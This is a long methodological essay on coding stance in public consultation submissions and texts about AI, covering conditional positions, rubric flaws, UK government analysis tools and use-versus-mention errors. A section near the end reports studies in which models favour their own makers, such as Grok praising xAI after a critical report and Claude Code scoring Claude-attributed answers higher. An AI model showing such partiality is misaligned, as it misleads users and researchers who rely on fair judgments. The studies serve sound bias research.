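Suppose a ministry proposes to require a licence for every delivery firm. One reply opens with "We welcome this consultation and share the ministry's concern for road safety," and continues, "The scheme would ruin half our members." The opening is a courtesy that writers on either side could use. A model that labels each sentence separately may well code the opening as support, which would cancel out the objection when the labels are counted.

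Another reply warns that "a licence may drive some small firms out of business". The hedge "may" makes the forecast less certain, but the writer is still giving a reason against the licence. The condition in a reply such as "We support a licence, provided that firms with a single van are exempt" limits what the writer is agreeing to.

A coder can distinguish a courtesy, a hedge and a condition by deleting the phrase and checking whether the writer's position changes. Deleting the courtesy leaves the objection unchanged, and deleting "may" makes the warning firmer without changing its direction. Deleting the clause about single vans does change the position, because the writer then accepts a scheme that covers everybody.

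A coder who mistakes courtesy for support will code an opposing submission as supportive. One who takes "may" to mean that the submitter has no view will record a false abstention, and one who ignores a condition will record an offer to bargain as an endorsement.

The phrase "in principle" is harder to classify. In "The Association could in principle support licensing, provided that small firms are exempt", it may mean that the Association accepts the idea and is negotiating over details. If ten pages of objections follow, it is probably a polite refusal. A coder has to read the rest of the submission to decide which is meant.

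Requests for exemption show even less about the writer's overall stance. "Hospitals should not need a licence for their own vans" opposes one application of the rule but doesn't show the writer's view of courier firms. Questions can be just as hard to code. Most readers would take "How will twelve inspectors visit 40,000 firms?" as criticism, but a supporter or an opponent could ask "Does a firm that hires vans by the day need a licence?" to get information. Models sometimes mistake sincere rhetorical questions for irony, so the codebook should state how to treat both rhetorical questions and requests for information.

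### A food-benefit rule with two labels

Coding the stance of submissions can look nearly solved when the only labels are support and oppose. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models code 1,260 public comments on a US proposal about which foods a shop must stock to accept SNAP, the federal benefit that helps poor households buy food.

Each model coded the comments using five differently worded prompts, which asked for a stance and for a theme in the model's own words. Each model then coded the comments ten times using a rubric of 17 themes that nutrition researchers had developed for the same comments. The researchers checked the results against 150 comments they had coded by hand. The table shows average accuracy.

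| Model | Stance, open prompts | Stance, rubric | Theme, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 93% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 93% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.3% | 91% | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 92% | 41% |

Mistral Medium had the highest stance accuracy with the open prompts and the lowest theme accuracy. The stance scores are too close to rank the models, because three percentage points on 150 comments is four or five comments. The 29-point gap on themes is more than 40 comments. But choosing one theme out of 17 is harder than coding stance, and many comments make several arguments, so a model's answer could differ from the coder's and still be defensible.

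Comments on this rule are easy to classify as support or opposition. Many commenters state their side, like the dietetics intern who wrote "I highly support this proposal". A model could also often guess the side from the subject alone, because supporters' arguments in the rubric are about nutrition, health and access to food, while most of the opponents' arguments are about a shop's costs, shelf space, refrigerators and spoiled stock.

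Campaign letters make the task even easier. Near-copies of nine templates account for 475 of the 1,260 comments (38%), and a model that classifies a template correctly will probably classify all its copies correctly too. The paper doesn't report how many of the 150 test comments supported the rule, so we can't tell what a program would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

The open prompts also allowed only two answers, with no "neutral" option. This removes the main source of error in GPT-5.6's coding of Chinese online conversations, where the model seldom confused "favour" with "against" but often made mistakes involving "neutral".

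Coding with two labels can miss a conditional position, as in one comment from a convenience-store worker. The worker mentions "stocking more and more fresh and healthy foods" as customers' tastes change, but objects to a requirement to display a set number of units of each product, because perishable food would spoil. Najera and colleagues describe the comment as opposition. They may be right, but the objection they quote is to a single requirement, and the worker might accept a rule without it.

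The rubric also creates a problem by tying stance to theme. Under the prompt, the model must find the theme definition closest to the comment's main point and copy the stance attached to it. "Rule Ambiguity", the theme for comments that want the rule defined more clearly, has "oppose" attached, so a supporter who mostly asks for clarity is coded as an opponent.

The rubric prompt allows two other stance values, "Unknown" and "facilitators to implementation", but none of the 17 definitions uses the second. The instructions refer to 20 definitions, so three may be missing. Judging by the name of the unused value, the missing definitions could have covered comments on how to make the rule work, a category that would fit many conditional supporters.

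The four models disagreed about whether the commenter supported or opposed the rule on 80 comments with the open prompts and on 110 with the rubric. In one of these cases, for which the paper gives the labels, Gemini chose "oppose" and gave themes such as "Retailer Burden", while the other models chose "support" and mostly gave themes about access to food. One of GPT-5.4's themes was "Access Exception". The commenter may have backed the rule but asked for leniency towards some shops, which could explain the split, but the paper doesn't print the comment.

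Checking where models disagree is an easy way to look for mixed positions, but it won't find all of them, because models that can only answer "support" or "oppose" may all choose the same ill-fitting label. The human labels don't resolve these cases either, because they record only one reading of each comment.

### How many claims ask for changes

A much larger collection suggests that requests for changes are very common. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 42.3 million comments on US federal rules from 2016 to 2026. Language models split the comments into single-point claims and linked them to the provisions they addressed. For a benchmark of 558 rulemakings with 43,371 such claims, a model also labelled what each commenter wanted the agency to do.

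| Direction of the claim | Share of human claims | Label in a two-way scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Modify | 43.8% | unclear |
| Oppose | 30.4% | oppose |
| Support | 12.2% | support |
| Inform | 10.9% | neither |
| Exempt | 2.7% | unclear |

Only 42.6% of the claims fit a two-way scheme. Adding the label "none" covers claims that merely inform the agency, but the researcher still needs a rule for the 46.5% that ask for a modification or an exemption. That rule can determine whether net stance is positive or negative. Leaving these claims out of both counts gives a net stance of −18 points, counting them all as support for an amended rule gives +28, and counting them all as opposition to the draft gives −65.

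A single blanket rule would miscode some conditional positions. A US transport proposal would have made airlines tell passengers when staff loaded their wheelchairs into the hold and when they unloaded them. One commenter wanted airlines to tell passengers if a wheelchair was *not* loaded, but not necessarily to report every loading and unloading. This commenter accepts the provision's purpose but wants a lighter version.

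Another commenter asked an agency to "indefinitely" extend a two-year period for selling off certain heaters. The request is worded as an amendment, but it would remove the time limit. The label "modify" could cover both requests.

The percentages are shares of claims, not of commenters. A commenter who rejects a rule outright and then suggests five improvements in case it goes ahead contributes one "oppose" claim and five "modify" claims. The benchmark also counts near-identical campaign letters once, however many people sent them. If most of those letters simply support or oppose the rule, the share of people asking for modifications is lower than 43.8%.

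Splitting comments into claims can also remove the stance. In one worked example, the American Civil Liberties Union writes that it "opposes" a plan to exempt a government records system from parts of a privacy law. Llama-3.3-70B turned the comment into five claims about legal risks and likely consequences, none of which includes the statement of opposition. A model given only one of those claims has to infer that the writer opposes the plan.

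The appendix lists claim direction among nine steps whose labels nobody had yet checked, and the paper doesn't include the prompt that defines the five directions. People did check eleven other steps, but the paper's two accounts of that check differ. According to the main text, they checked 50 labels from each step and found 95% of them correct. According to the appendix, one annotator, who could see the model's answers, checked no more than ten labels per step and agreed with 97 of the 102 that could be decided.

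The decimals therefore mean little, but the overall pattern could hold even if many labels were wrong. If a third of the claims labelled "modify" or "exempt" were really plain support or opposition, about 42% of all claims would still not fit naturally into a two-way scheme.

Mixed positions may also become more common as people use language models to draft their submissions. Spangher and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write the claims it expected the public to make about each proposal. The same labelling classed 85.9% of these claims as requests for modifications and only 5.1% as opposition. The model was predicting comments rather than drafting them for someone with a known view. But if it drafts the same way, a researcher could mistake a change in writing tools for a softening of opposition over the years.

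### What the UK government's scores measure

The UK government has tested two tools that analyse free-text answers to consultations. The Incubator for AI, a government technology team, built Consult, and the Department for Transport built its Consultation Analysis Tool with the Alan Turing Institute. In both tools, language models propose a list of themes for each question, officials revise the list, and models then assign the themes to each answer. An answer can have several themes.

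The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on health and disability benefits with 17 questions. It doesn't name the language model. 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. They saw the themes Consult had assigned and could remove them or add others. Two people reviewed each answer separately in one phase, and one person reviewed each answer in a later phase.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) also reports a blind test, in which people coded the answers without seeing the tool's labels. The tool runs Google's Gemini models several times and assigns a theme only if most runs produce it.

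| Comparison | Answers | Reviewers saw the tool's themes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult: two reviewers with each other | 17,000 | yes | 0.71 |
| Consult: tool with one reviewer, later phase | 70,738 | yes | 0.82 |
| Transport tool: blind test | 9,098 | no | 0.75 |
| Transport tool: live use | 720 | yes | 0.93 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's themes matched a reviewer's more closely than two reviewers' themes matched each other. But the scores for these two comparisons come from different answers in different phases, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes between the phases. A reviewer who leaves a suggested theme in place also raises the tool's score, whether out of agreement or haste, and the median review took 19 seconds.

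The review procedure can make a large difference to scores, as results for answers from a campaign website show. When two people reviewed each answer, Consult's F1 was 0.46 against one set of reviewers and 0.42 against the other, and the two sets scored 0.48 against each other. In the later phase, with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored 0.86. The tool may have had better themes by then, or the later reviewers may have been more willing to accept its suggestions, but the evaluation does not separate these explanations.

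The transport tool also scored higher when reviewers started from its answers (0.93) than in the blind test (0.75). The questions and respondents differed too, so seeing the tool's labels may not explain the whole gap. In the blind test, the tool and the human coders agreed on 93% of decisions about whether a theme was present, but agreement was easy because most themes are absent from most answers. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.71. The Department for Transport reports that, on the questions where it could compare them, the tool generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, or better.

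These scores measure how well a tool assigns themes, and a theme usually identifies what an answer is about. In the invented consultation, "cost of the licence" would be the right theme both for a firm that finds the fee ruinous and for one that finds it reasonable. A tool could therefore assign the theme perfectly without recognising either firm's stance. Some themes do imply a stance, such as "Benefits (general)", which the department found in older consultations. Neither evaluation measures stance separately, so a reader can't calculate stance accuracy from the F1 scores.

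The averaging also penalizes a missed condition lightly. Suppose an answer supports a proposal and asks for an exemption, and the reviewer assigns a theme to each. If the tool finds only the support, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 for that answer is 0.67. The score falls by only a third, even though the tool has recorded a conditional supporter as an unconditional one. Omissions were also the more common fault in Consult's evaluation, where reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498.

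Neither evaluation reports results for sarcastic or hedged answers. The Department for Transport says its reviewers found cases where the tool misread the sentiment of an answer or "read too much between the lines", but it does not say how many. One user asked for an explanation of the tool's limitations so that they could watch for such cases.

The department hoped to flag doubtful labels using the probabilities that a model assigns to its own answers. This failed because the models assigned probabilities near 100% to every label the team tested, including those that reviewers thought were wrong. Researchers who want to find hedged submissions will need another signal.

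The transport tool has an option that avoids part of the problem. If a consultation asks people to tick "agree" or "disagree" before they explain themselves, the tool can list the themes for each group separately. The stance then comes from the respondents, and the model only has to sort their reasons.

Policy submissions that include both a tick-box answer and written comments could provide a large test of stance coding. A researcher would hide the ticks, have a model infer each respondent's stance from the comments, and compare the results with the ticks. Respondents who tick "agree" and then write a page of objections would provide conditional cases that are otherwise hard to find.

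### Labels that can hold a mixed position

None of these evaluations measures how accurately models label conditional support. The closest result is from Khursheed and colleagues' study of British parliamentary speeches, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified only 2 of the 13 speeches with mixed positions. Thirteen speeches are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that a model may rarely use a "mixed" label even when the codebook offers one.

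Models also disagree about which claims count as opposing. For the benchmark of Spangher and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of claims about the same proposal and labelled them as the same, related, different or opposing. When four other models judged a sample of the pairs, they confirmed only 18% to 33% of those it had labelled opposing. They labelled most of the rest "related", meaning that the claims make different but compatible points. When two models both chose either "same" or "opposing", they agreed on which one 71% to 84% of the time.

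The label "mixed" is also too vague, because it covers people who accept half of a proposal, people who would accept all of it on one condition, and people who see arguments on both sides. An ordered scale would separate some of these, with labels such as "support as drafted", "support with changes", "balanced", "oppose unless changed" and "oppose outright". The label "none" has to stay off the scale, because a text that doesn't address the proposal is not halfway between support and opposition.

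With an ordered scale, a researcher can use the version of alpha that treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. In the example from Hayes and Krippendorff, this gave a much higher figure for the same codes, so a study should state which version it reports.

The scale is weak because it combines strength of feeling and conditions in one measure. A lukewarm supporter who asks for no changes and an enthusiast who insists on one exemption could both be coded as "support with changes".

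To avoid this, the coder uses separate codes for the writer's stance towards the proposal as drafted, the writer's stance if the government makes the requested change, and the change itself. The table applies these codes to invented replies about the delivery licence.

| Reply | As drafted | If changed | Change requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We share the ministry's aims, but a licence is the wrong tool." | against | – | – |
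| "We support a licence if single-van firms are exempt." | not stated | favour | exempt single-van firms |
| "We oppose a licence unless single-van firms are exempt." | against | not stated | exempt single-van firms |
| "Hospitals should not need a licence." | not stated | not stated | exempt hospitals |
| "A licence may close some small firms, but we need one." | favour | – | – |

The writers of the two replies about single-van firms want the same exemption but commit themselves to different positions. The one who would support a licence "if" the firms are exempt has promised to support the amended scheme. The one who opposes it "unless" they are exempt has only opposed the current scheme, and could still object to the next draft. Many people use the two forms loosely. The codebook should specify whether coders may infer the position a writer leaves unstated, because doing so changes the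 totals.

These codes also let the researcher report more than one total. A ministry that wants to know how its draft would be received needs the count in the "as drafted" column, while one choosing between amendments needs to know how many people each change would win over.

Researchers can check the codes more easily if the model must quote the words that set the condition. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for 4,322 responses to the European Commission's call for evidence on a planned Digital Fairness Act. GPT-5-nano assigns topics rather than stances, but it must support each topic with an exact quotation. The researchers matched 99.1% of the quotations to the source text.

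Two features of that system would need to change for stance coding. First, the prompt asks for the smallest quotation that clearly supports the topic. The model could therefore quote "We support a licence" from a sentence that goes on to set a condition, which would be accurate but misleading. Second, the system sends long PDF submissions to the model one paragraph at a time. The model would then read a condition on the ninth page without the statement of support on the first, or a polite opening without the objection that follows. Asking for whole sentences and supplying as much of the submission as the model can handle would be safer.

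Provision-by-provision coding makes each provision a separate target. It suits submissions like the one about wheelchairs, because the coder can record agreement with one duty and disagreement with another. It also requires many more decisions. The rulemakings in the benchmark of Spangher and colleagues average about 41 provisions and 25 distinct comments each, so a typical case has roughly 1,000 possible provision-comment pairs. Many comments address only a few provisions, so most pairs are empty.

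To reduce the work, the researchers used a search system and a small classifier to pick out likely pairs, then used GPT-5-mini to identify the matches. They tested GPT-5-mini on 274 known links between comments and agency responses in the 2017 dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. With an ordinary prompt, its output agreed with the known answers only 67% of the time. It tended to label two texts as unrelated when they took opposite sides. After the researchers added an instruction that a text can address another by disagreeing with it, agreement rose to 96%.

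The same mistake in matching comments to provisions would drop opponents' comments more often than supporters', so an unpopular clause could look popular. The researcher should therefore check the matching separately for supporting and opposing comments before counting stances.

Half of the provisions in the collection that drew any comment drew no more than two distinct ones, so the net stance for a clause may reflect only a couple of people or a single campaign. Adding up the stances on each provision doesn't give a stance towards the whole proposal either, because a commenter may want the law despite objecting to most of its clauses, or oppose it because of just one. The coder therefore has to ask a separate question about the proposal as a whole, and record "none" if the submission contains no answer.

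## Dismissive remarks, quoted opinions and texts about AI

Some writers dismiss a proposal, a technology or somebody's worry as too silly to argue about. These remarks are hard to code as "favour", "against" or "none" because their targets vary. In texts about AI, for example, a writer can belittle what the technology does, the danger it poses or the people who want to regulate it.

### How writers dismiss a target

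"It is only autocomplete" compares an AI system to the phone feature that suggests the next word. "Doomers" is a belittling label for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Writers can also be dismissive without such a label, as the following invented examples show.

| Device | Example | What the writer belittles |
|---|---|---|
| Scare quotes | The firm's "intelligent" assistant lost my order. | The claim that the assistant is intelligent |
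| Faint praise | It writes a very neat thank-you letter. | Everything else it is supposed to do |
| Rhetorical question | Shall we license pocket calculators next? | A proposal to license AI |
| Mock agreement | Quite right, my toaster is plotting against me. | The worry that AI is dangerous |

Several of these are easy to misread. The faint praise contains only favourable words, so a model that relies on tone may code it as support. Mock agreement is a kind of irony, and models sometimes take irony literally. Scare quotes look like ordinary quotation marks, so the customer who complains about an "intelligent" assistant may have copied the word from an advertisement.

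"Against" and "none" are both wrong labels for the stance towards AI in the remark "It is only autocomplete." "None" is wrong because the writer plainly has an attitude. "Against" is wrong because the writer may happily use the system every day, and because the label would group the writer with people who want to stop AI, many of whom hold the opposite view, that it is powerful.

The sentence is easier to code when the target is narrower. It opposes the claim that AI systems understand what they write, but it takes no stance on a law to regulate them. Someone who agrees with it might conclude that autocomplete needs no law, or that the law should stop companies from selling autocomplete as a doctor.

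A codebook can list dismissal as a separate attitude and tell coders to ask what the writer wants people to stop taking seriously. A writer who dismisses "doomers" is targeting a group of people and, through them, their worry about AI. A list of insulting words can't replace that question, because someone who writes "I'm a doomer and proud of it" uses the same word to endorse the worry.

### Whose opinion a label records

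Dismissive remarks in a text often come from someone the writer is quoting or paraphrasing. An invented news report illustrates this: "The minister called opponents of the data centre 'doomers'. Their spokeswoman said he had swallowed the sales brochure. Parliament votes in May." The report contains two dismissals, neither made by the reporter. If a model must give the whole report one label, "favour", "against" and "none" are all defensible. Recording the holder, target and attitude of each opinion keeps them separate.

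| Holder | Target | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| The minister | Opponents of the data centre | dismissal |
| The spokeswoman | The minister's case for it | dismissal |
| The reporter | The data centre | none |

To measure a newspaper's own stance, researchers should count only the opinions it expresses in its own voice. If they want to know which opinions reached its readers, they should also count those of everyone it quotes. This second count is useful because an editor can favour opponents by quoting only them, without adding any comment. Combining the two counts would make a newspaper look hostile whenever it quoted a critic.

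When a policy submission states someone else's view, that view is often an opponent's. An invented example is "The industry tells you that licensing will kill innovation. It said the same about seat belts." The first sentence states an argument against licensing, but the writer seems to support licensing. A program that codes each sentence separately will probably record the first as an objection to licensing.

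Splitting a text can still help if each piece shows whose opinion it contains. Citizens' contributions to consultations often cover several topics, and *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) describes a way to turn them into opinions that can each be understood alone. This made it easier for software to group similar opinions. To be understood alone, the sentence about innovation would have to include "the industry says". *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) provides Korean news articles, each with one stance label for the whole article and others for its segments. Five language models coded whole articles more accurately when they also received segment labels produced by another model.

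The best direct test of whether models can tell a writer's own words from borrowed ones comes from work on hate speech and misinformation. Philosophers distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it, and Sperber and Wilson drew on this to explain irony. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected hateful or false statements and replies that rebut them. One reply reads, "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." It mentions the false phrase to deny it. The researchers asked models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it.

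| Error | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: mention taken for use | 6.8% | 20.0% |
| Hate speech: use taken for mention | 20.0% | 4.4% |
| Misinformation: mention taken for use | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| Misinformation: use taken for mention | 49.8% | 3.9% |

GPT-4 made fewer errors overall, but it treated about a fifth of the rebuttals as if their writers meant the words they were attacking. Much of GPT-3.5's apparent advantage on rebuttals came from answering "mention" too often.

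Mistaking a mention for a use was linked to errors in later labels. When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hateful statements and 10.2% of the replies to false ones. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken a mention for a use, and 4.5% of those in which it had not. Explaining the difference between use and mention in the prompt reduced the errors.

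GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so its error rates are a poor guide to theirs. But the mistake would be more harmful in stance coding, because the model would attribute to a writer the opinion the writer is attacking. Quotation marks help only to a limited extent, since people often leave them out in informal writing.

### Separate codes for capability, risk and policy

Even when the holder is clear, "AI" is too broad a target. Suppose a government proposes to license the developers of large AI systems and receives three short comments (all invented):

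- "It is only autocomplete. Nobody needs a licence to sell a typewriter."
- "It is only autocomplete, and hospitals are letting it write prescriptions. License it before someone dies."
- "The doomers said the same about electricity. These machines will cure cancer."

The table gives each one separate codes for what the writer thinks AI can do, how dangerous they think it is, and their stance on the licence.

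| Comment | Capability | Risk | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | dismissed | slight | against |
| Prescriptions | dismissed | serious | favour |
| Electricity | high | dismissed | none |

The first two writers dismiss the technology in the same words but want opposite laws. The second thinks the system is dangerous because it is not clever enough for the work hospitals give it. A coder with a single label for stance towards AI would probably choose "against" for these two comments and "favour" for the third. Net stance towards AI would then be −33 points, while net stance towards the licence is zero.

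Two cells in the table are debatable. The first writer never mentions danger, and the code "slight" is inferred from the comparison with a typewriter, so a strict codebook would require "not stated". The third writer says nothing about the licence, but a model may associate the word "doomers" with opponents of regulation and answer "against". That could be a good guess about the writer's view, but it isn't in the text. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer may want the state to license it as strictly as medicines.

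Real comments can also require coders to separate what a writer thinks of AI's abilities from what they want the government to do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) prints two nearly identical comments to the US government, one from an animation artist and the other from the owner of a small animation business. Both write that companies trained AI systems on their work without consent, that the systems now compete with them for clients, and that the law should not give AI companies special exemptions from copyright. Neither writer dismisses the technology, since both think it is good enough to take their customers. Labeling the comments "against AI" would be defensible, but it would hide their one request, that the government refuse such exemptions.

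Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, apply a similar idea to the policies themselves. They argue that debates about AI policy often reduce to two opposing positions, and score each proposal on five attributes, including national security, antitrust, and civil and human rights. The scores measure how strongly a proposal emphasises each attribute, not whether anyone supports the proposal, so a study of submissions would still need a code for stance.

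### What studies of AI policy submissions measured

In February 2025 the US government asked the public what its AI Action Plan, a statement of national priorities for AI, should contain. It published 10,068 responses that April. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the responses, officials first removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. Readers therefore can't tell from the published collection how many people sent the same letter.

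Researchers have used language models and other software to analyse these and similar responses. Three of the main studies measured worldviews, topics and citations, but not stance.

For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School study, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash to assign each of the 10,068 responses up to two of six worldviews: Accelerationist, Responsible AI Advocate, Open AI Innovator, Safety Advocate, Public Interest AI and National Security Hawk. A worldview describes a writer's priorities, so two Safety Advocates could disagree about a particular law. None of the six labels is meant for people who think AI is useless or that the country should reject it.

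Because of that gap, the model gave no valid second label to 463 responses. Carvão and colleagues describe these responses as deeply sceptical of AI, with many dismissing it as overhyped and some calling for a halt to its development.

The model also discarded 485 responses, because the prompt told it to drop any that were "unserious, off-topic, or too vague". One of them read, "AI has no place in the future of America. It is a huckster scam…" The researchers say they removed such comments for lack of constructive input, whatever view they expressed. That is reasonable in a search for policy ideas, but it would bias a count of opinions, since a dismissal that gives no argument is likely to look unserious. The direction of the bias is uncertain, because another discarded comment asked the government to "bring some data centers to Utah". The 485 responses would have to be coded to find out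 which kind was more common.

The prompt could also lead the model to confuse mentioning a phrase with using it. It lists phrases typical of each worldview, such as "compete with China" for Accelerationists, though it warns the model not to rely on them alone. If a critic writes that companies say "compete with China" whenever they want to escape a law, the model could code the critic as an Accelerationist, even though the worldview belongs to the companies.

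Before the full analysis, the researchers compared Gemini's labels with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on about 99% of institution types and 85% of worldviews. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) reports that models agreed with one another more than with human coders, so Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo could easily have agreed on some wrong worldview labels.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) analyses letters from the same consultation using word counts and topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about the effects of AI on people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The researchers conclude that the finished Action Plan mainly reflects the concerns of the private sector. Like the themes in the UK government's tools, these topics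 show what each group wrote about but not which side it took.

Tran and colleagues counted the evidence that people cite in comments on AI policy. They began with 13,698 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information, and excluded 10,452 (76%) because they were shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the excluded comments. After further exclusions, such as near-duplicate campaign letters, 2,664 comments remained. The researchers state that their data don't record which policies a comment endorses.

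Short comments seldom cite research, so a study of citations can reasonably leave them out. A stance study that copied the rule would lose most of the public's comments, even though one sentence is enough to take a position. It would exclude all three invented comments about the licence. If the 2,664 remaining comments were evenly split on some question, and the excluded short ones were 70% against and 30% in favour, net stance would be zero without the short comments and about −32 points with them.

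The missing comments are not necessarily hostile to AI. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined an earlier US consultation on AI models that anyone can download and run. Individuals sent 241 of the 326 comments (74%). The 81 individuals who stayed anonymous strongly favoured open-source AI, so leaving out their comments would have made it look less popular.

Short comments also tend to give a coder less context, so excluding them may raise a stance study's reported accuracy just by removing some of the hardest texts. Separate totals for short and long comments, and for individuals and organisations, would show how much this exclusion affects the results.

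### AI in the news and on social media

Studies of AI in the news have also tended to measure something close to stance rather than stance itself. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares which AI risks news outlets report in different countries and, within the United States, across the political spectrum. A newspaper can report a risk to warn about it, to quote someone who is worried or to mock the worry, and a count of risks does not distinguish between these.

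Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to code the tone of English-language news articles and the lesson each seemed to convey. The articles came from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. Of the 12,924 articles, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The rest matched the same keyword search but were about something else.

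North American articles about AI had a 33% probability of being negative, against 13% to 15% in the other regions. Much of this difference seems to reflect a gloomier style of news rather than unusual hostility to AI, because North American comparison articles on other subjects were even more negative, at 41%. North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to convey a lesson about caution, but taking tone into account reduced that gap to 5 points.

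An article's tone and the lessons drawn from it can both differ from its author's stance. A report on a fraudster who cloned a voice has a negative tone even if its author admires the technology, and a cautionary lesson may come from an expert the reporter quotes. To check the lessons, people rated how relevant the models' keywords were to 100 articles about AI. They rated GPT-4o's keywords at least moderately relevant for 96% of the articles and Gemini's for 82%. But a keyword such as "risk" can be relevant to an article without showing whether its author or someone in the story was worried.

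The largest study that did code stance towards an AI system is *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025). It labelled 3.8 million tweets from the two months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT. The discussion became more critical over that time, mainly because more sceptical people joined it; early users mostly did not change their minds.

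The researchers also matched users' occupations to the skills those jobs require. They expected people who write for a living to be more sceptical, since ChatGPT threatened their work. Tweets by people in occupations that need more writing skill were less likely to be positive than neutral, but no more likely to be negative.

A single label makes this result hard to interpret. A copywriter who thinks ChatGPT writes badly and one who fears it writes well enough to replace her could both post negative tweets, but only the second fits the economic explanation. A separate code for capability would distinguish them. If any dry mockery was labelled "neutral", the result would also understate the hostility. Many users also posted text that ChatGPT had written, so some of the words in the tweets are not their own.

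### Whether models judge criticism of AI differently

A language model that codes opinions about AI is in a sense coding opinions about itself and the company that made it. No published study appears to have tested whether models give criticism of AI different stance labels from matched criticism of something else. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Models from four of the companies were more favourable when the story was about their own maker. On a scale from 0 (no such partiality) to 1 (the most possible), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. In one case, a user asked xAI's Grok 4.3 how to respond to a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's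 posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Grok advised the user to change nothing and praised the company's transparency.

The researchers found no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. They did find it in models from four other companies, and in each case the company's newest model was the least partial. They also checked whether the models that scored the answers, a task closer to text coding, favoured answers written by their own company's models, and found no such bias. But the scorers did not know which model had written each answer, and the check doesn't show whether a model would soften its label for a text that criticises its maker.

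*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on grading, a task closer to coding texts. AI programming agents rated a spreadsheet of answers that were all written by one model but attributed to different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to answers attributed to Claude Opus 3 than to those attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

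In another test, Betley and colleagues showed models a tweet that criticised language models and tagged an AI company, then asked how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI. Claude models' answers varied with the company tagged, in a way that favoured Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The models had to make a forecast, not say what the tweet's author thought.

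Models may also favour AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models on salary estimates and found that changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimates by about 10%. All 11 overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for closely matched non-AI jobs. These results are a reason to test stance coding for bias, but they don't show that it is biased, because a model that overvalues AI jobs could still read a complaint about AI correctly.

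A researcher could easily run such a test by taking critical comments about one AI company, replacing its name with another's, and checking whether the labels change. Replacing "AI" with the name of another technology would test for a more general bias, as long as the comment still made sense.

Hiding the submitter's name where possible is also safer. The prompt in the Harvard study asked Gemini to identify the submitter, allowed it to use the filename as a clue, and asked for the worldview in the same answer. Gemini could therefore have identified a submission as coming from Google, its own maker, while classifying it. Finke and Casper found no partiality in Google's models, so this may have done no harm. Identifying submitters in one run and coding the text in another, without the filename, would remove most of the risk. Names inside the text are harder to remove, because a comment that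 accuses OpenAI of theft makes little sense without its target.

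## What context, prompts and training change

Hiding a submitter's name removes one source of bias, but it also removes a clue to whether the text is sincere. A forum post that reads "Great, another tax cut for the rich—just what we needed!" could be sincere or sarcastic, but a reader who knows that its author is a socialist will have little doubt that it is sarcastic. Researchers have tried giving models this kind of background, describing the target of the stance, changing the prompt and training models on labelled texts.

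### Profiles of the author

A profile summarises what an author has written elsewhere. It should reduce literal readings and false abstentions on texts too short to interpret alone. In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested profiles on posts from politics.com, an American forum whose users had stated their political affiliation. They reserved a random 30% of each user's posts for testing and had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarise the rest, so a profile could draw on posts written after the one being coded.

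Each profile is a form with fields for the user's usual topics, tone, friends and enemies, and political leaning. Gemini had to fill in the political leaning as "left", "right" or "unknown".

Seven models then labelled 200 posts as left or right. Their accuracy rose from between 34.0% and 42.5% without profiles to between 53.5% and 74.0% with them. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved the least, by 17.5 percentage points, and Grok 2 the most, by 38.5 points.

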